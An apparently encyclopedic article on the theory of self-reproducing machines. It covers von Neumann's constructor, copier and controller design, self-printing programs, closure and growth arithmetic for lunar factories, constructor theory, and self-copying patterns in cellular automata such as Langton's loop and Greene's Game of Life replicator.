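# Self-reproduction and self-maintenance of artificial systems

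## What self-reproduction and self-maintenance mean for a machine

A self-reproducing machine builds another machine like itself, which can then do the same. Bacteria do this, and since the late 1940s mathematicians and engineers have asked what an artificial system would need to do it too. John von Neumann developed the first serious theory, and practical proposals followed. *Artificial Living Plants* (Moore, 1956) described a seashore machine that would build copies of itself from air, sea water and sand, for people to harvest like a crop. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presented a NASA team's design for a factory on the Moon that would build more factories.

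A self-maintaining machine obtains its own energy, replaces worn parts and corrects its own faults. Machines can have this ability without being able to reproduce, and the reverse is also possible. Von Neumann's design, for example, could copy itself but had no capacity for repair. Self-maintenance and self-reproduction are easily confused because organisms do both.

### A robot in a stockroom

Von Neumann's first model was a robot in a "sea" of spare parts. As Freitas and Gilbreath describe it, the robot has an arm and a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and if not, throws it back and tries again. Once it has two correct parts, it joins them and looks for the third. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Kemeny estimated in *Man Viewed as a Machine* (1955) that the body would have at least 32,000 parts,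 probably including vacuum tubes, photoelectric cells, motors and batteries.

What does the robot need if it is to leave a working copy behind?

A self-reproducing machine needs instructions, and so does its copy. A newly assembled copy has an empty memory and cannot operate until the parent copies its own instruction tape into it and switches it on. Von Neumann's architecture lets a machine carry a complete description of itself without needing a description of that description, and so on forever. Reproduction also fails if the copy runs but cannot build a copy of its own. The NASA team therefore wanted a "Fertility Test", in which the replica has to build a replica itself, to show that the parent had passed on the ability to reproduce.

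A self-reproducing machine needs a means of building. For the robot in the story, this is an arm, a way to tell a motor from a battery, and a way to fasten one to the other. The machine also needs materials. Somebody stocked the robot's room with them, and Moore points out that the robot and its offspring can keep building only as long as the stock lasts. Finally, the machine needs energy for every reach and weld. Taylor and Dorin note in *From Idea to Reality* that von Neumann's work left out fuel and energy.

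His design also left out upkeep, and Taylor and Dorin judge the basic machine very vulnerable to any outside damage. A robot that cannot repair itself has to be extremely reliable at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 32,000 placements carries a one in ten thousand chance of a fault that stops the robot for good. The robot would then finish its copy about 4 times in 100. If the chance were one in a million, it would finish about 97 times in 100.

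A system that reproduces and maintains itself needs instructions, a means of building, materials, energy and upkeep. How hard these needs are to meet depends on where the copying happens. A program that copies itself inside a computer has to bring only the instructions, because the computer and the people who run it provide the other four. A factory on bare ground has to provide all five.

### How much the surroundings may supply

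A living organism reproduces, in Kemeny's account, by making another like itself "out of inert matter surrounding it", so the robot's use of ready-made parts does not in itself disqualify it. In Scientific American's *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself* (1959), L. S. Penrose, who designed self-reproducing devices of his own, remarked that people might class a machine capable of building itself with perpetual motion engines. The comparison would be fair if reproduction meant making something out of nothing. In that sense, Kemeny argued, no machine can reproduce, "but neither can a human being".

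That rule allows the stockroom. Freitas and Merkle argue for this, and they are right that organisms depend heavily on parts they did not make. Humans must take in about ten amino acids ready-made, along with vitamins, minerals and oxygen. Even photosynthetic cyanobacteria, whose diet is about the simplest in biology, need light, carbon dioxide and some trace minerals.

The rule lets in too much. Von Neumann saw this and warned against choosing parts that are too large and too capable, because then, in words that Taylor and Dorin quote, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". He thought it equally useless to start from single atoms, because anyone who did would get stuck on physics and never reach the question of how to organise a machine. He offered only common sense, not a rigorous criterion, for choosing parts between these extremes.

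The NASA team illustrated the warning with a long row of identical industrial robots, all complete except that every robot after the first is missing one fuse. The first robot picks up a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up as an exact duplicate. The second can do the same for the third, so the row would even pass the Fertility Test. The team calls this "almost the most trivial case of replication imaginable", because nearly all the organisation was already present in the row before the first robot moved.

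The team resolved this by treating reproduction as a matter of degree. The fuse robot is at one end of the scale, and at the other is an imaginary machine that could copy itself out of a plasma of mixed isotopes, given enough energy. The team suggested ranking real cases between them by the length of the shortest program that can carry out the copying. The fuse robot needs only enough code to find a fuse and a socket. One of von Neumann's designs, in which every part is already in place and needs only a signal to give it the right properties, requires about a million bits. The team estimated that a lunar factory starting from raw soil would require up to a trillion.

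The team places human beings somewhere in the middle, though its argument here is not rigorous. Specifying a 100-kilogram body atom by atom would take about 10^28 bits, against roughly 10^10 in the chromosomes, and the team attributes the difference to the Earth's rich environment. But a body doesn't need to be specified atom by atom, as the same study says a few pages earlier, so much of the difference is an artefact of the comparison.

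Program length also does not directly measure the work that went into the parts. Freitas and Merkle quote the roboticist Aristides Requicha, who says of copying DNA from two long prepared strands that the last step "may be kind of trivial compared with making the components". A claim that a machine has copied itself therefore means very little without a list of the parts it started with.

### Reproduction, growth, repair and manufacture

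Four distinct processes produce new machinery or keep existing machinery working. The definitions of the first three come from Freitas and Gilbreath.

- Reproduction is the complete manufacture, by a machine, of a physical copy of itself.
- Growth is an increase in a machine's mass through its own actions, with the original design intact.
- Repair is anything a machine does to itself that leaves the number of machines, their designed mass and their complexity as they were. Swapping an old subunit for a new one counts.
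- Manufacture by an outside factory is the ordinary case: the factory turns out a product and stays as it was, and the product plays no part in making the next one.

Cars cannot reproduce themselves, but that does not show that no machine can. The NASA study records an old jibe against self-reproducing machines that relies on this example: an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line.

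Growth and reproduction can look much alike from outside. The NASA team designed one lunar factory that builds separate copies of itself and another that expands from a 100-ton seed, the first set of machinery to land. The second could double its output repeatedly while remaining a single factory. The distinction makes little difference to someone who only uses the output, but it matters when something breaks. One fault in a central system might halt a single large factory, while separate factories would each have to fail separately for all production to stop.

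A machine that can make and fit all its own parts has most of the abilities it needs to build a copy of itself. But a machine that can copy itself cannot necessarily repair itself, as von Neumann's robot shows. A line of machines can last without repair if each one builds, on average, at least one working successor before it breaks down. A successor here is any system that an earlier one built, identical or not. The lunar designers expected later factories to differ from the first as people's requirements changed.

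Moore argued that the output of machines that copy themselves grows exponentially, whereas an ordinary automatic factory produces goods at a constant rate. He conceded that the factory would be simpler if all one wants is a product.

### Closure and vitamin parts

Closure is the share of its own materials, parts, energy and information that a system can supply for itself. A vitamin part is a component that a self-reproducing system cannot make and must import. Freitas and Merkle explain the analogy behind the name: people can reproduce, but they have to eat vitamin C, which most other vertebrates make internally. A system with complete closure still takes in ore and sunlight, but it collects them without help.

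Freitas and Merkle split closure into matter, energy and information, and think full closure is possible in all three. For matter and energy, they cite George Friedman's argument that the factories of the United States, taken together, can clearly produce more factories, since that is how the present ones were made. Critics object that this system includes people and would decline if they stopped having children. Freitas and Merkle reply that an economy that produces all of its own structure counts as self-reproducing whether humans or computers control it.

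That reply works for matter and energy. For information, it works only if human operators are defined as parts of the industry, because otherwise the industry imports essential control from outside. Freitas and Merkle separately cite computer viruses, which copy themselves without anyone directing them, as evidence on information. But viruses run on hardware that other people built and power. Industry therefore demonstrates closure in matter and energy, and viruses demonstrate it in information, but neither system demonstrates all three.

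A factory with 96% closure can make 96% of itself, but none of its copies will work until the other 4%, the vitamin parts, arrives. If the store holds vitamin parts for a hundred copies, the factory can complete only a hundred. If new sets arrive at ten a month, the population can grow by only ten a month, however fast the machines could otherwise multiply.

### The arithmetic of growth

If each machine builds x offspring per generation and keeps working alongside them, the population grows by a factor of 1 + x each generation. After n generations, a single machine has grown to a population of (1 + x)^n, counting the original. Ellery calculates in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016) that one offspring per machine per generation gives 1,024 machines after ten generations. Two offspring give 2,187 machines after seven generations and 1,594,323 after thirteen.

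Self-reproduction is attractive mostly for economic reasons. On Ellery's assumptions, landing a one-ton seed factory on the Moon would cost $2 billion, or $2 million per kilogram. Spread over a thousand copies of the factory, that cost would fall to $2,000 per kilogram, and over a million copies to $2.

All of this assumes that no machine fails, that every copy can reproduce as well as its parent, that parents never stop reproducing, and that parts and energy are unlimited. Each assumption strongly affects the result. For example, in one layout that Freitas and Gilbreath print, every lunar factory builds three replicas and then switches to making goods. After three generations there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories, whereas the formula gives 64.

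The effect of machine failures on population growth compounds over generations. Suppose each machine builds two offspring, but a third of all machines, old and new, fail in every generation. The population then doubles each generation instead of tripling, so one machine leads to 128 machines after seven generations instead of 2,187. If two thirds fail, the population doesn't grow.

The formula also doesn't measure time, since n counts generations and a generation may last a day or a decade. Moore judged designs mainly by their doubling time, the time a population of machines takes to double. Algae on a pond double in less than a week, while sequoias may take centuries. He thought machines that doubled in six months or a year would be very successful, but those that doubled only as fast as money at compound interest would be a poor investment. At one doubling a year, a single machine would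 have more than a billion descendants after thirty years.

Moore did not expect anyone to let the machines fill the oceans. Long before then, they would shade one another from the sunlight they ran on, so he proposed fitting them with wheels or a propeller to move each new machine away from the rest.

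## Von Neumann's design for a machine that builds itself

The growth calculations hold only if a machine can build another as capable as itself. When von Neumann began working on this problem in the late 1940s, there were two reasons to think this was impossible.

### Why it looked impossible

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann described two views about complexity that both seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that a machine must be more complicated than what it makes, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts people make with it. To build a product, he argued, a machine must contain a complete description of the product and also rules for carrying out the work, so each generation of machines would be simpler than the last. The second is that living things produce offspring as complex as themselves, and over long stretches of evolution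 their descendants have become more complex. Arthur Burks edited the lectures after von Neumann's death as part of *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

The other argument is a regress. If the machine contains its own description, the description is part of the machine, so a complete description must also describe itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann quantified this problem in a later manuscript, printed in the same book, where a machine is a pattern on a grid of cells and its description is a row of cells listing the state of every cell in the pattern. For a rectangular machine of n cells, the list takes up at least 2n + 12 cells, because each number and the comma after it take one cell each, so a machine of 100 cells would have to contain a description of at least 212 cells.

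### Constructor, copier and controller

Von Neumann got around both arguments by dividing the machine into three parts and attaching the description to them from outside. The description of any machine X is written φ(X).

- A is a universal constructor. Given φ(X), it builds X out of loose parts, and it uses up the description as it works.
- B is a copier. Given any description, it produces copies of it.
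- C is a controller. It switches A and B on in the right order, ties a description to the finished machine and cuts that machine loose.

Von Neumann modelled A on a result of Alan Turing, who had proved in the 1930s that a single computing machine can imitate any other if given a description of it. In the same way, A can build any machine when given its description. A's size is fixed, yet it can build things larger and more complicated than itself, because the extra complexity is in the description. B is much simpler than A. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a talk from 1948, von Neumann compares B to a machine that reads a punched tape and punches an identical one.

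None of this yet answers the argument about complexity, as von Neumann admitted. A builds X only from a description as complex as X, and two copies of a tape are no more complex than one. The answer comes from choosing A + B + C itself as the machine X. One full cycle then runs like this:

| Step | What happens | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Somebody attaches φ(A + B + C) to A + B + C | One machine, one description |
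| 1 | C switches on B, which turns the description into three copies | One machine, three descriptions |
| 2 | C switches on A, which reads one copy, builds a second A + B + C and uses up that copy | Two machines, two descriptions |
| 3 | C ties one description to the new machine and releases it | Two machines, each with its own description |

In the lecture, B makes only two copies of the description, which leaves the parent without one and unable to reproduce again. Burks points out that a third copy fixes this. In the 1948 talk, A builds before B copies, and the design also works in that order.

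The cycle uses the description in two ways. A reads it as instructions, and B copies it mark by mark, regardless of what the marks mean. Since φ(A + B + C) describes the three parts but not itself, A builds a machine with no description attached. B supplies the missing description by copying the tape, which it can do without a description of that tape. This avoids an infinite regress because the description never has to include a description of itself.

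Von Neumann argued that it is not circular for A + B + C to build from a description of itself, because he had specified all three parts for an arbitrary X before choosing a particular one. The designer writes and attaches the description only after the design is complete, and attaching it does not change the three parts. No part can reproduce alone, since A only builds, B only copies, and C only switches, ties and cuts.

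### An extra machine, and errors that pass to the offspring

If φ(A + B + C + D) is attached to A + B + C, where D is any other machine, A + B + C builds A + B + C + D and attaches a copy of the description to it. The offspring is more complex than its parent, which the argument about complexity had ruled out. It can also reproduce, and all its descendants include D.

Von Neumann took a mutation to be a random change of one element anywhere in the system. Its consequences depend on where it falls:

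- In the body of A, B or C, it usually stops the machine from reproducing. A damaged C might fail to switch A on at the right time, for example.
- In the part of the description that specifies A, B or C, it leads to an altered offspring, which is usually sterile.
- In the body of D, it affects that one machine. The offspring has the original D, because A works from the description. As Rocha (2025) explains in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, only changes in the description pass to the next generation.
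- In the part of the description that specifies D, it produces an offspring with a changed machine D′ and a description of D′. That offspring's own offspring will have D′ too.

Most random changes therefore end the line of descent. Those that persist are mainly in the description of parts that are not needed for reproduction. In the manuscript, von Neumann also suggested devices that would rewrite the description in response to a machine's experiences, so that offspring would inherit the effects of those experiences. He called this a step in the right direction but did not develop the idea.

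### A machine afloat among its parts

The architecture does not specify what the machines are made of. Von Neumann's first answer was the robot in a sea of parts, which Burks named the kinematic model because it deals only with movement and contact. Von Neumann described its parts most fully to a few friends in June 1948, and Burks later pieced the list together from their notes and memories. Four of the eight kinds of part handle signals. One produces them, and the other three combine them using "or", "and" and "and not". The remaining four are a rigid girder, a muscle that shrinks to nothing when it receives a signal, an organ that welds two parts together and an organ that cuts them apart.

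When a part bumps into the machine, the machine tests it to identify it. A signalling part passes a signal on, a girder does not, and a muscle contracts. To join two girders, the machine uses one muscle to pull them together and another to pull the welding organ to the same spot. The organ welds the girders, and the muscles relax.

The tape is also a long chain of girders, so B can make new tapes from the same floating stock. A side girder at a joint stands for 1, and a bare joint stands for 0. The chain is easy to copy because B can go along it link by link. A working machine is harder to copy because its parts connect in all directions, which makes it difficult even to keep track of the ones already counted.

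This model was a sketch, and von Neumann never proved that it would work. He also conceded that starting from ready-made parts left out half the problem, possibly the more important half, because he no longer had to explain how such parts arise from ordinary matter. He moved to a cellular automaton with 29 possible states per cell to develop a rigorous proof.

### The threshold, and what von Neumann was after

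Von Neumann concluded from the design that machines below some minimum level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build their equals or superiors, a process that can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of elementary parts, though he had no good estimate. Kemeny's figure for the stockroom robot was 32,000, but any such number depends on how much each part can do.

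The design supports half of this conclusion, that machines containing A, B and C can escape the decline, but it does not show that everything simpler must decline. Von Neumann conceded that nobody yet knew how to define complexity for this purpose. He also knew that growing crystals make more of themselves even though they are very simple. To exclude them, he counted something as self-reproducing only if it can also pass on mutations.

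That move suggests that copying was not his main interest. Barry McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, argues that later readers, beginning with Burks, mistook the problem for one about reproduction. Burks then had to exclude trivial cases, such as a grid on which any cell that is "on" switches on its neighbours. In 1970 he proposed that a true self-reproducer must also be able to compute whatever a Turing machine can. Three years later Gabor Herman described cells that spread like a crystal and each contain the head of a universal Turing machine. These cells meet Burks's requirement, but their reproduction is still trivial.

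On McMullin's reading, von Neumann wanted to know how machines can build machines more complex than themselves, again and again, with no upper limit. A solution would be a large family of machines, from simple to very complex, in which every member can reproduce and changes to the descriptions lead from one member to another. Von Neumann's design provides such a family, which consists of A + B + C + D for every possible D. All the members share A, B and C, so changing D's description leads to another member that can still reproduce.

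McMullin's reading also explains why A has to be universal. Freitas and Merkle quote the judgement that universal construction is "absurdly overkill" for self-replication alone. A machine that only had to copy itself would need a constructor able to build one thing, but if its descendants may turn into anything, the constructor must be able to build whatever they become.

The lectures support McMullin's reading, since von Neumann opens the topic with the puzzle about complexity and presents the design as its solution. The later manuscript supports it less clearly, because there von Neumann lists self-reproduction and evolution as separate questions, promises a full answer to the first, and says that the second is still too vague to answer properly. Growth in complexity was therefore his larger aim, but he set out to prove only the part about construction and reproduction. A path from simple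 to complex descriptions also does not guarantee that any population will follow it. In *Artificial Knowledge*, McMullin (1992) concluded that no artificial system had yet shown substantial growth of knowledge through Darwinian evolution.

### The parallel with DNA

Cells also separate these two uses of a description. Ribosomes correspond to A because they build proteins by following instructions transcribed from DNA. Enzymes called polymerases correspond to B because they copy the DNA without translating it. Von Neumann presented the scheme in 1948, four years after an experiment identified DNA as the carrier of inheritance and five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published its structure.

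The separation was not obvious at the time. In *What Is Life?* (1944) the physicist Erwin Schrödinger called chromosomes "architect's plan and builder's craft in one". The biologist Sydney Brenner, whom Rocha quotes, says this is wrong because the chromosomes contain a description of the machinery that does the building, while the machinery itself is elsewhere in the cell.

Viruses show how separate a description is from the machinery that builds from it. As Freitas and Gilbreath describe it, a virus has no machinery for reading DNA or making proteins. Its DNA enters a cell, and the cell's machinery follows the new instructions and makes virus particles until the cell bursts. A general-purpose constructor will likewise build from any description it receives, including one that leads to its own destruction.

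The parallel has limits. Von Neumann thought that a gene probably holds general cues rather than a complete description. Rocha makes the related point that a gene specifies only a chain of amino acids, which then folds into a working shape without further instructions. A dividing cell also shares its existing machinery between its two daughter cells, whereas A builds a whole new machine before C attaches the tape.

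The design does match biology closely in one respect. Damage to A is usually fatal, and organisms on Earth show almost no variation in the genetic code, the table that assigns three-letter "words" of DNA to amino acids. The code has 64 words for 20 amino acids. This redundancy absorbs some reading errors but gives no protection if a word's assignment changes, because every gene that uses the word then means something different. Rocha expects machines evolving on von Neumann's plan to keep A nearly unchanged for the same reason.

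### Programs that print themselves

The regress also arises in a purely logical form, when a program must print its own complete text without looking it up. A print command has to contain whatever it prints, so the program seems to need a copy of itself inside itself.

The solution is von Neumann's. Consider this sentence as an instruction:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

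Anyone who obeys it writes out exactly the same sentence. The words in quotation marks are the description. Their first appearance in the output is as a live instruction, and their second is as inert quoted text. In the programming language Python the same trick takes two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name s. That text is a template for the whole program, in which %r marks where the stored text belongs. The second line prints the template with %r replaced by the stored text in quotation marks. The output is the same two lines.

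The logician Stephen Kleene had proved a much more general result in 1938, now known as the recursion theorem. For any computation Q that works on a program's text x and some other input y, there is a program p that, when run on y, gives the result Q(p, y). In other words, for anything that can be computed from a program's text, there is a program that computes it from its own text.

To prove this, leaving y aside, let T be a program that takes any program text x, writes out the text of the combined program "x with x as its input", and performs Q on that text. When T runs with T as its input, it writes out "T with T as its input", which is the text of the program that is running, and performs Q on it. If Q is "print", the program prints itself.

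So a system can have a complete description of itself without paradox. In 1963 C. Y. Lee and James Thatcher each reached a similar result for machines. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, such a machine has circuits that contain a description of everything in the machine except those circuits. When a signal triggers the circuits, they write this description into memory. The machine then works out from the output how the circuits must be built, and adds a description of them to complete the whole.

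### Reading the body instead of a description

Von Neumann considered whether a machine could reproduce by examining itself instead of using a stored description. He imagined a machine tool that would search over any object, list its parts and connections, and build a copy from the list. He called this "quite close to self-reproduction", since somebody could set the tool to copy itself.

Von Neumann preferred to have the machine build its copy from a stored description instead of inspecting the original directly. His later manuscript gives the main reason, which is that an inspector has to stimulate a part to find out what state it is in. In a live machine, this may set off other parts and change the original while the inspector is still reading it. A description on tape stays the same while it is read. He also suspected that direct self-copying would run into a logical paradox, like the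 ones that arise when a definition refers to a list that includes the definition.

In the 1970s Richard Laing showed that machines can reproduce by self-inspection. One of his schemes starts with two identical machines, one running and one switched off. The running machine reads the other twice and produces another such pair. In a scheme from 1976, a single machine reproduces without a stored description of itself. A built-in routine makes a small analyser, which moves over the machine and reports the type and position of each part. The machine builds its duplicate from this report. The analyser is a separate device and examines the machine one piece at a time, which avoids the critics' objection that an inspecting organ can never inspect itself.

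Von Neumann therefore overstated the problem of paradox. His practical worry was sound, and Laing addressed it by assuming machines that can identify every kind of component and reach all of them without taking anything apart, neither of which the machines in von Neumann's cellular model can do.

Another drawback of copying by inspection is that the copy includes any damage. If one sound part in a thousand goes wrong in each generation, and each new machine copies the body as found, nearly 10% of the parts would be wrong after a hundred generations. Under von Neumann's scheme, a worn gear is not copied, and only errors on the tape accumulate. However, inspection also passes on useful changes to the body. Freitas and Gilbreath nonetheless recommend the stored description as the main method for real machines, because the alternatives are more complicated. They see inspection as a useful extra,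 since a machine that has both can find faults by comparing its body with its description.

The distinction is hard to draw for programs, because the body and the description may be the same string of symbols. Earlier writers classified the self-copying programs in Tierra, a simulated world inside a computer, as self-inspectors. Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, argues that they instead copy a description, as organisms copy their genes, though he concedes that the distinction is blurred.

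### What accurate copying needs when physics contains no design

Von Neumann showed that his architecture is enough for self-reproduction, though Laing's machines reproduce themselves with a different one. Chiara Marletto has since argued that *accurate* self-reproduction from simple materials requires von Neumann's architecture.

Her argument uses constructor theory, David Deutsch's proposal to state the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. The theory uses the word "constructor" more broadly, for anything that can bring about a transformation and then do so again, such as a catalyst or a car factory. A task is possible if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it.

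Some physicists, including Eugene Wigner, had claimed that organisms could reproduce accurately only if the laws of physics were tailored for it. Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, assumes the opposite, which she calls "no-design laws". Nature supplies only simple things in quantity, such as light, water and small molecules. These can perform a few simple steps with limited accuracy, and they never produce anything like a bacterium directly. Her argument then runs through the example of a car factory:

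1. Nature contains no ready-made car builder, so the factory has to follow a recipe. The smallest steps must be ones that happen unaided, as when aluminium oxidises in air.
2. The machinery that carries out the steps is not specific to cars, since a robot that makes door handles could help to build other things. Only the recipe is specific. The factory therefore consists of a recipe and general machinery that follows it.
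3. Everything wears out, so the factory must renew both. A recipe for the recipe would bring back the regress, and the laws of physics do not contain the recipe. The only option left is to copy it blindly, one unit at a time.
4. Copying produces errors, and high accuracy requires correcting them. Correction is possible only if the units take separate values, as letters do. On a continuous scale every value is allowed, so none can count as a mistake.

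A self-reproducer is a factory that builds another such factory. It must therefore consist of a digital recipe (von Neumann's φ), machinery that copies the recipe (B), and machinery that builds from it (A). Self-reproduction requires only laws of physics that allow digital information to exist, and enough time and energy.

Marletto also argues that self-inspection limits how accurate copies can be, because a scanner working from a bacterium without a recipe could not tell a fault from a feature. When a machine is built from a recipe, faults in the parent's body do not carry over.

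Marletto uses "accurate" to mean accuracy that can keep improving towards perfection, starting from raw materials with no design in them. The claim therefore doesn't cover crystals and short strands of RNA, which copy crudely, or a machine of Laing's kind that starts with well-made parts and needs to last only a few generations.

The claim also rests on reasoning alone so far. In *Tests of constructor theory*, Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) repeat that a high-fidelity description is both necessary and sufficient. They report experiments on other branches of the theory, including a single-photon experiment on why some processes cannot be reversed, but only sketch possible directions for testing the theory of life.

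## Self-copying patterns in cellular automata, and what counts as copying oneself

A robot in a sea of parts involves too much physics for anyone to prove that it works. Von Neumann's friend Stanisław Ulam, a mathematician, suggested putting the constructor, copier and controller in a simpler world, a cellular automaton. Its space is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At each step, all the cells update together by the same local rule, under which a cell's next state depends only on its own present state and those of its near neighbours. A machine in this world is a pattern of states, and building one means changing the states of blank cells.

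### A small example

Sipper (1998), in *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication*, uses the parity rule as an illustration. In a simple version of it, the grid is a single row of 0s and 1s. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Suppose the row starts with the pattern 1101. With dots for 0s, it develops like this:

```
Start    ....11.1....
Step 1   ...111..1...
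Step 2   ..11.111.1..
Step 3   .111.1.1..1.
Step 4   11.1....11.1
```

At step 4 there are two copies of the pattern, and at step 12 there are four. Every pattern multiplies under this rule, not just 1101, though longer ones take more steps.

### Von Neumann's 29 states

Von Neumann's rule has no such built-in copying. Its 29 states are more like a kit of electrical parts, in five families:

- One blank state, which fills most of the grid.
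- Eight ordinary transmission states, which act as wires. A wire points in one of four directions and either carries a signal or does not.
- Eight special transmission states, a second set of wires. When a signal from one kind of wire reaches a wire of the other kind, it turns that wire blank.
- Four confluent states, which act as junctions. A junction sends a signal on only if every ordinary wire pointing into it carries one at the same moment.
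- Eight sensitised states, which a blank cell passes through on its way to becoming a wire or a junction.

To build something, the machine extends a line of wire, the constructing arm, until the tip points at a blank cell. A signal from the tip sensitises the cell. What the cell becomes depends on whether a signal arrives at each of the next few steps. If 1 stands for a signal and 0 for a gap, the sequence 10000 makes an ordinary wire pointing east, 1001 makes one pointing west, and 1111 makes a junction. Each new cell takes four or five steps. The machine can also retract the arm by sending signals that blank out its tip. The machine follows its tape in this way until the new machine is complete but inert, and then a signal starts the new machine.

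Von Neumann never specified every cell of his machine, and Sipper reports estimates of between 50,000 and 200,000 cells for the whole thing. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation in 1995, using three extra states to make the design more compact. Its body has 6,329 cells, its tape has 145,315, and one copy takes about 63 billion steps. They published it before seeing it reproduce, because a simulator running a thousand steps a second would have needed two years. A faster algorithm later cut this to minutes, and in 2008 William Buckley published self-reproducers that work with the original 29 states.

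### Smaller designs and what they gave up

In 1968, Edgar Codd reduced the number of states to eight and kept both universal computation and universal construction, but his machine was less compact. When Tim Hutton built an explicit version in 2009, it had about 283 million cells. John Devore had already modified Codd's rule in the 1970s and reduced the machine to about 95,000 cells.

In 1984, Christopher Langton simplified self-copying patterns much further by dropping the requirement that they be universal constructors. He observed that living things probably aren't universal constructors either, so he looked for the smallest structure that could copy itself.

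Langton's pattern is a loop of 86 cells with a short arm. As Sipper describes it, signals circulate inside the loop between two walls of sheath cells. Where the arm joins the loop, each signal splits in two. One copy goes round the loop again, and the other travels down the arm, where it acts as an instruction to extend the arm or turn a corner. After enough turns, the arm closes into a second loop, which already contains the signals it needs to grow its own arm. The signals are therefore both carried out as instructions and copied, like the contents of von Neumann's tape. The whole cycle takes 151 steps. A loop with no free space around it becomes a static pattern.

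Others made even smaller self-copying patterns. John Byl's loop has 12 cells, and the smallest structure that James Reggia and colleagues found has five. Some researchers added abilities back by making loops that carry and run a program. Other loops evolve.

Conway's Game of Life posed a different challenge because its rule wasn't designed for copying. Each cell is live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Dave Greene built the first self-reproducer in the Game of Life in 2013. The pattern's description of itself is a stream of gliders, five-cell patterns that travel diagonally. According to LifeWiki's entry *Linear propagator*, the last version fits in a box about 3.7 million cells on each side and takes 88,965,198 steps per cycle. The gliders make two passes to build the offspring and one more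 to copy the description.

Greene was not satisfied with this replicator. In *New Technology from the Replicator Project* (2013), he explained that each parent can produce only one offspring, which then blocks the parent from producing another. After ten cycles there are 11 machines, instead of the 1,024 that doubling every cycle would give.

| Design | States per cell | Size | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
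| Von Neumann | 29 | 50,000 to 200,000 cells (estimates) | – |
| Codd | 8 | About 283 million cells | Compactness |
| Devore | 8 | About 95,000 cells | – |
| Langton | 8 | 86 cells | Universal construction and computation |
| Byl | 6 | 12 cells | The same, and the inner wall of the loop |
| Greene | 2 | A box of 3.7 million by 3.7 million cells, mostly empty | More than one offspring per parent |

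### When the rule does the copying

If a five-cell pattern can count as copying itself, a single cell might too. In one simple automaton, each cell is 0 or 1, and any cell next to a 1, including diagonally, becomes 1 and stays that way. A single 1 becomes a block of nine after one step and a block of 441 after ten. The 1s have "reproduced", but the rule does all the copying, so it would be odd to put this example in the same class as von Neumann's machine.

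It is surprisingly hard to define self-reproduction in a way that excludes trivial copying. Moore proposed early on that a pattern is self-reproducing if, for any number you choose, the grid will at some time contain at least that many separate copies of it. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová point out in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) that a spreading 1 meets this criterion. Lohn and Reggia added the requirement that the pattern change shape along the way. This excludes the 1s, but 1101 under the parity rule still qualifies because it changes shape at every step.

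Burks's requirement that a self-reproducer also be a universal computer would exclude both. Langton objected that it would also exclude every natural self-reproducer, since nobody had shown any of them to be equivalent to a Turing machine.

*A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (Adams and Lipson, 2009) raises a further difficulty. Every self-copying pattern in a cellular automaton relies on the automaton's rule, just as a bacterium relies on physics to copy itself. If this reliance made copying trivial, all copying would be trivial. A useful criterion therefore has to separate patterns that use the rule to copy themselves from patterns that the rule would copy anyway.

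### Doubrovinski's test

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, proposes to find out by interfering with the pattern. Change part of it at the start, run the rule again, and see what happens to the offspring. A pattern is a self-reproducer if it can be divided into two parts, a code and a machine, that meet four conditions:

1. The whole pattern multiplies without limit, and blank cells separate each copy from its surroundings.
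2. Most random changes to the code reappear in the offspring, and most random changes to the machine do not.
3. A short program can work out the machine from the code.
4. Without the machine, the code does not multiply.

The second condition is the distinction biologists make between the germ line and the body. Offspring inherit mutations in the parent's germ line but not the parent's scars. Similarly, the offspring of von Neumann's machine inherit changes to the parent's tape but not changes to its constructor.

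A copy need not be identical to its parent. An object counts as a copy if a short program could produce it from the parent, another short program could recover the parent from it, and the surroundings alone do not account for it. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of how much information it contains, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Doubrovinski posed the problem and directed the work, and the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the definition and wrote the proofs.

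Interfering with a system can reveal how it copies itself when observation can't. Imagine two worlds in which each object consists of a tape and a machine. In one, the parent builds the offspring's machine by reading the tape, while in the other it ignores the tape and duplicates its own machine. As long as nothing goes wrong, the two histories are identical in every detail. But if you damage the initial machine in each world, the offspring will be sound in the first world and have the same damage in the second.

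The infection rule fails the first condition. The 1s spread as a solid block, and Doubrovinski proves that the number of separate blocks can never increase, whatever the starting pattern. The infection rule fails only because copies must have blank cells around them, not because the rule itself does the copying.

The parity rule is a better test, since its copies are properly separate. Doubrovinski uses a version on a two-dimensional grid, where each cell takes the parity of its four neighbours, and proves that every pattern in it multiplies without limit. The rule's copying fails the fourth condition because it copies the code whether or not there is a machine. In the example above, if we treat the final 1 of 1101 as the machine and the first two 1s as the code, then blank out the machine, there are two copies of 11 after four steps. The same happens however we divide the pattern, and Doubrovinski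 proves this for patterns of any size.

Von Neumann's machine ought to pass, but nobody has proved that it does. Doubrovinski proves only that an implementation passes if three hypotheses hold:

- It produces exact, separate copies without end.
- Changes to its tape are inherited, and changes to its machinery are not.
- Its tape cannot multiply alone.

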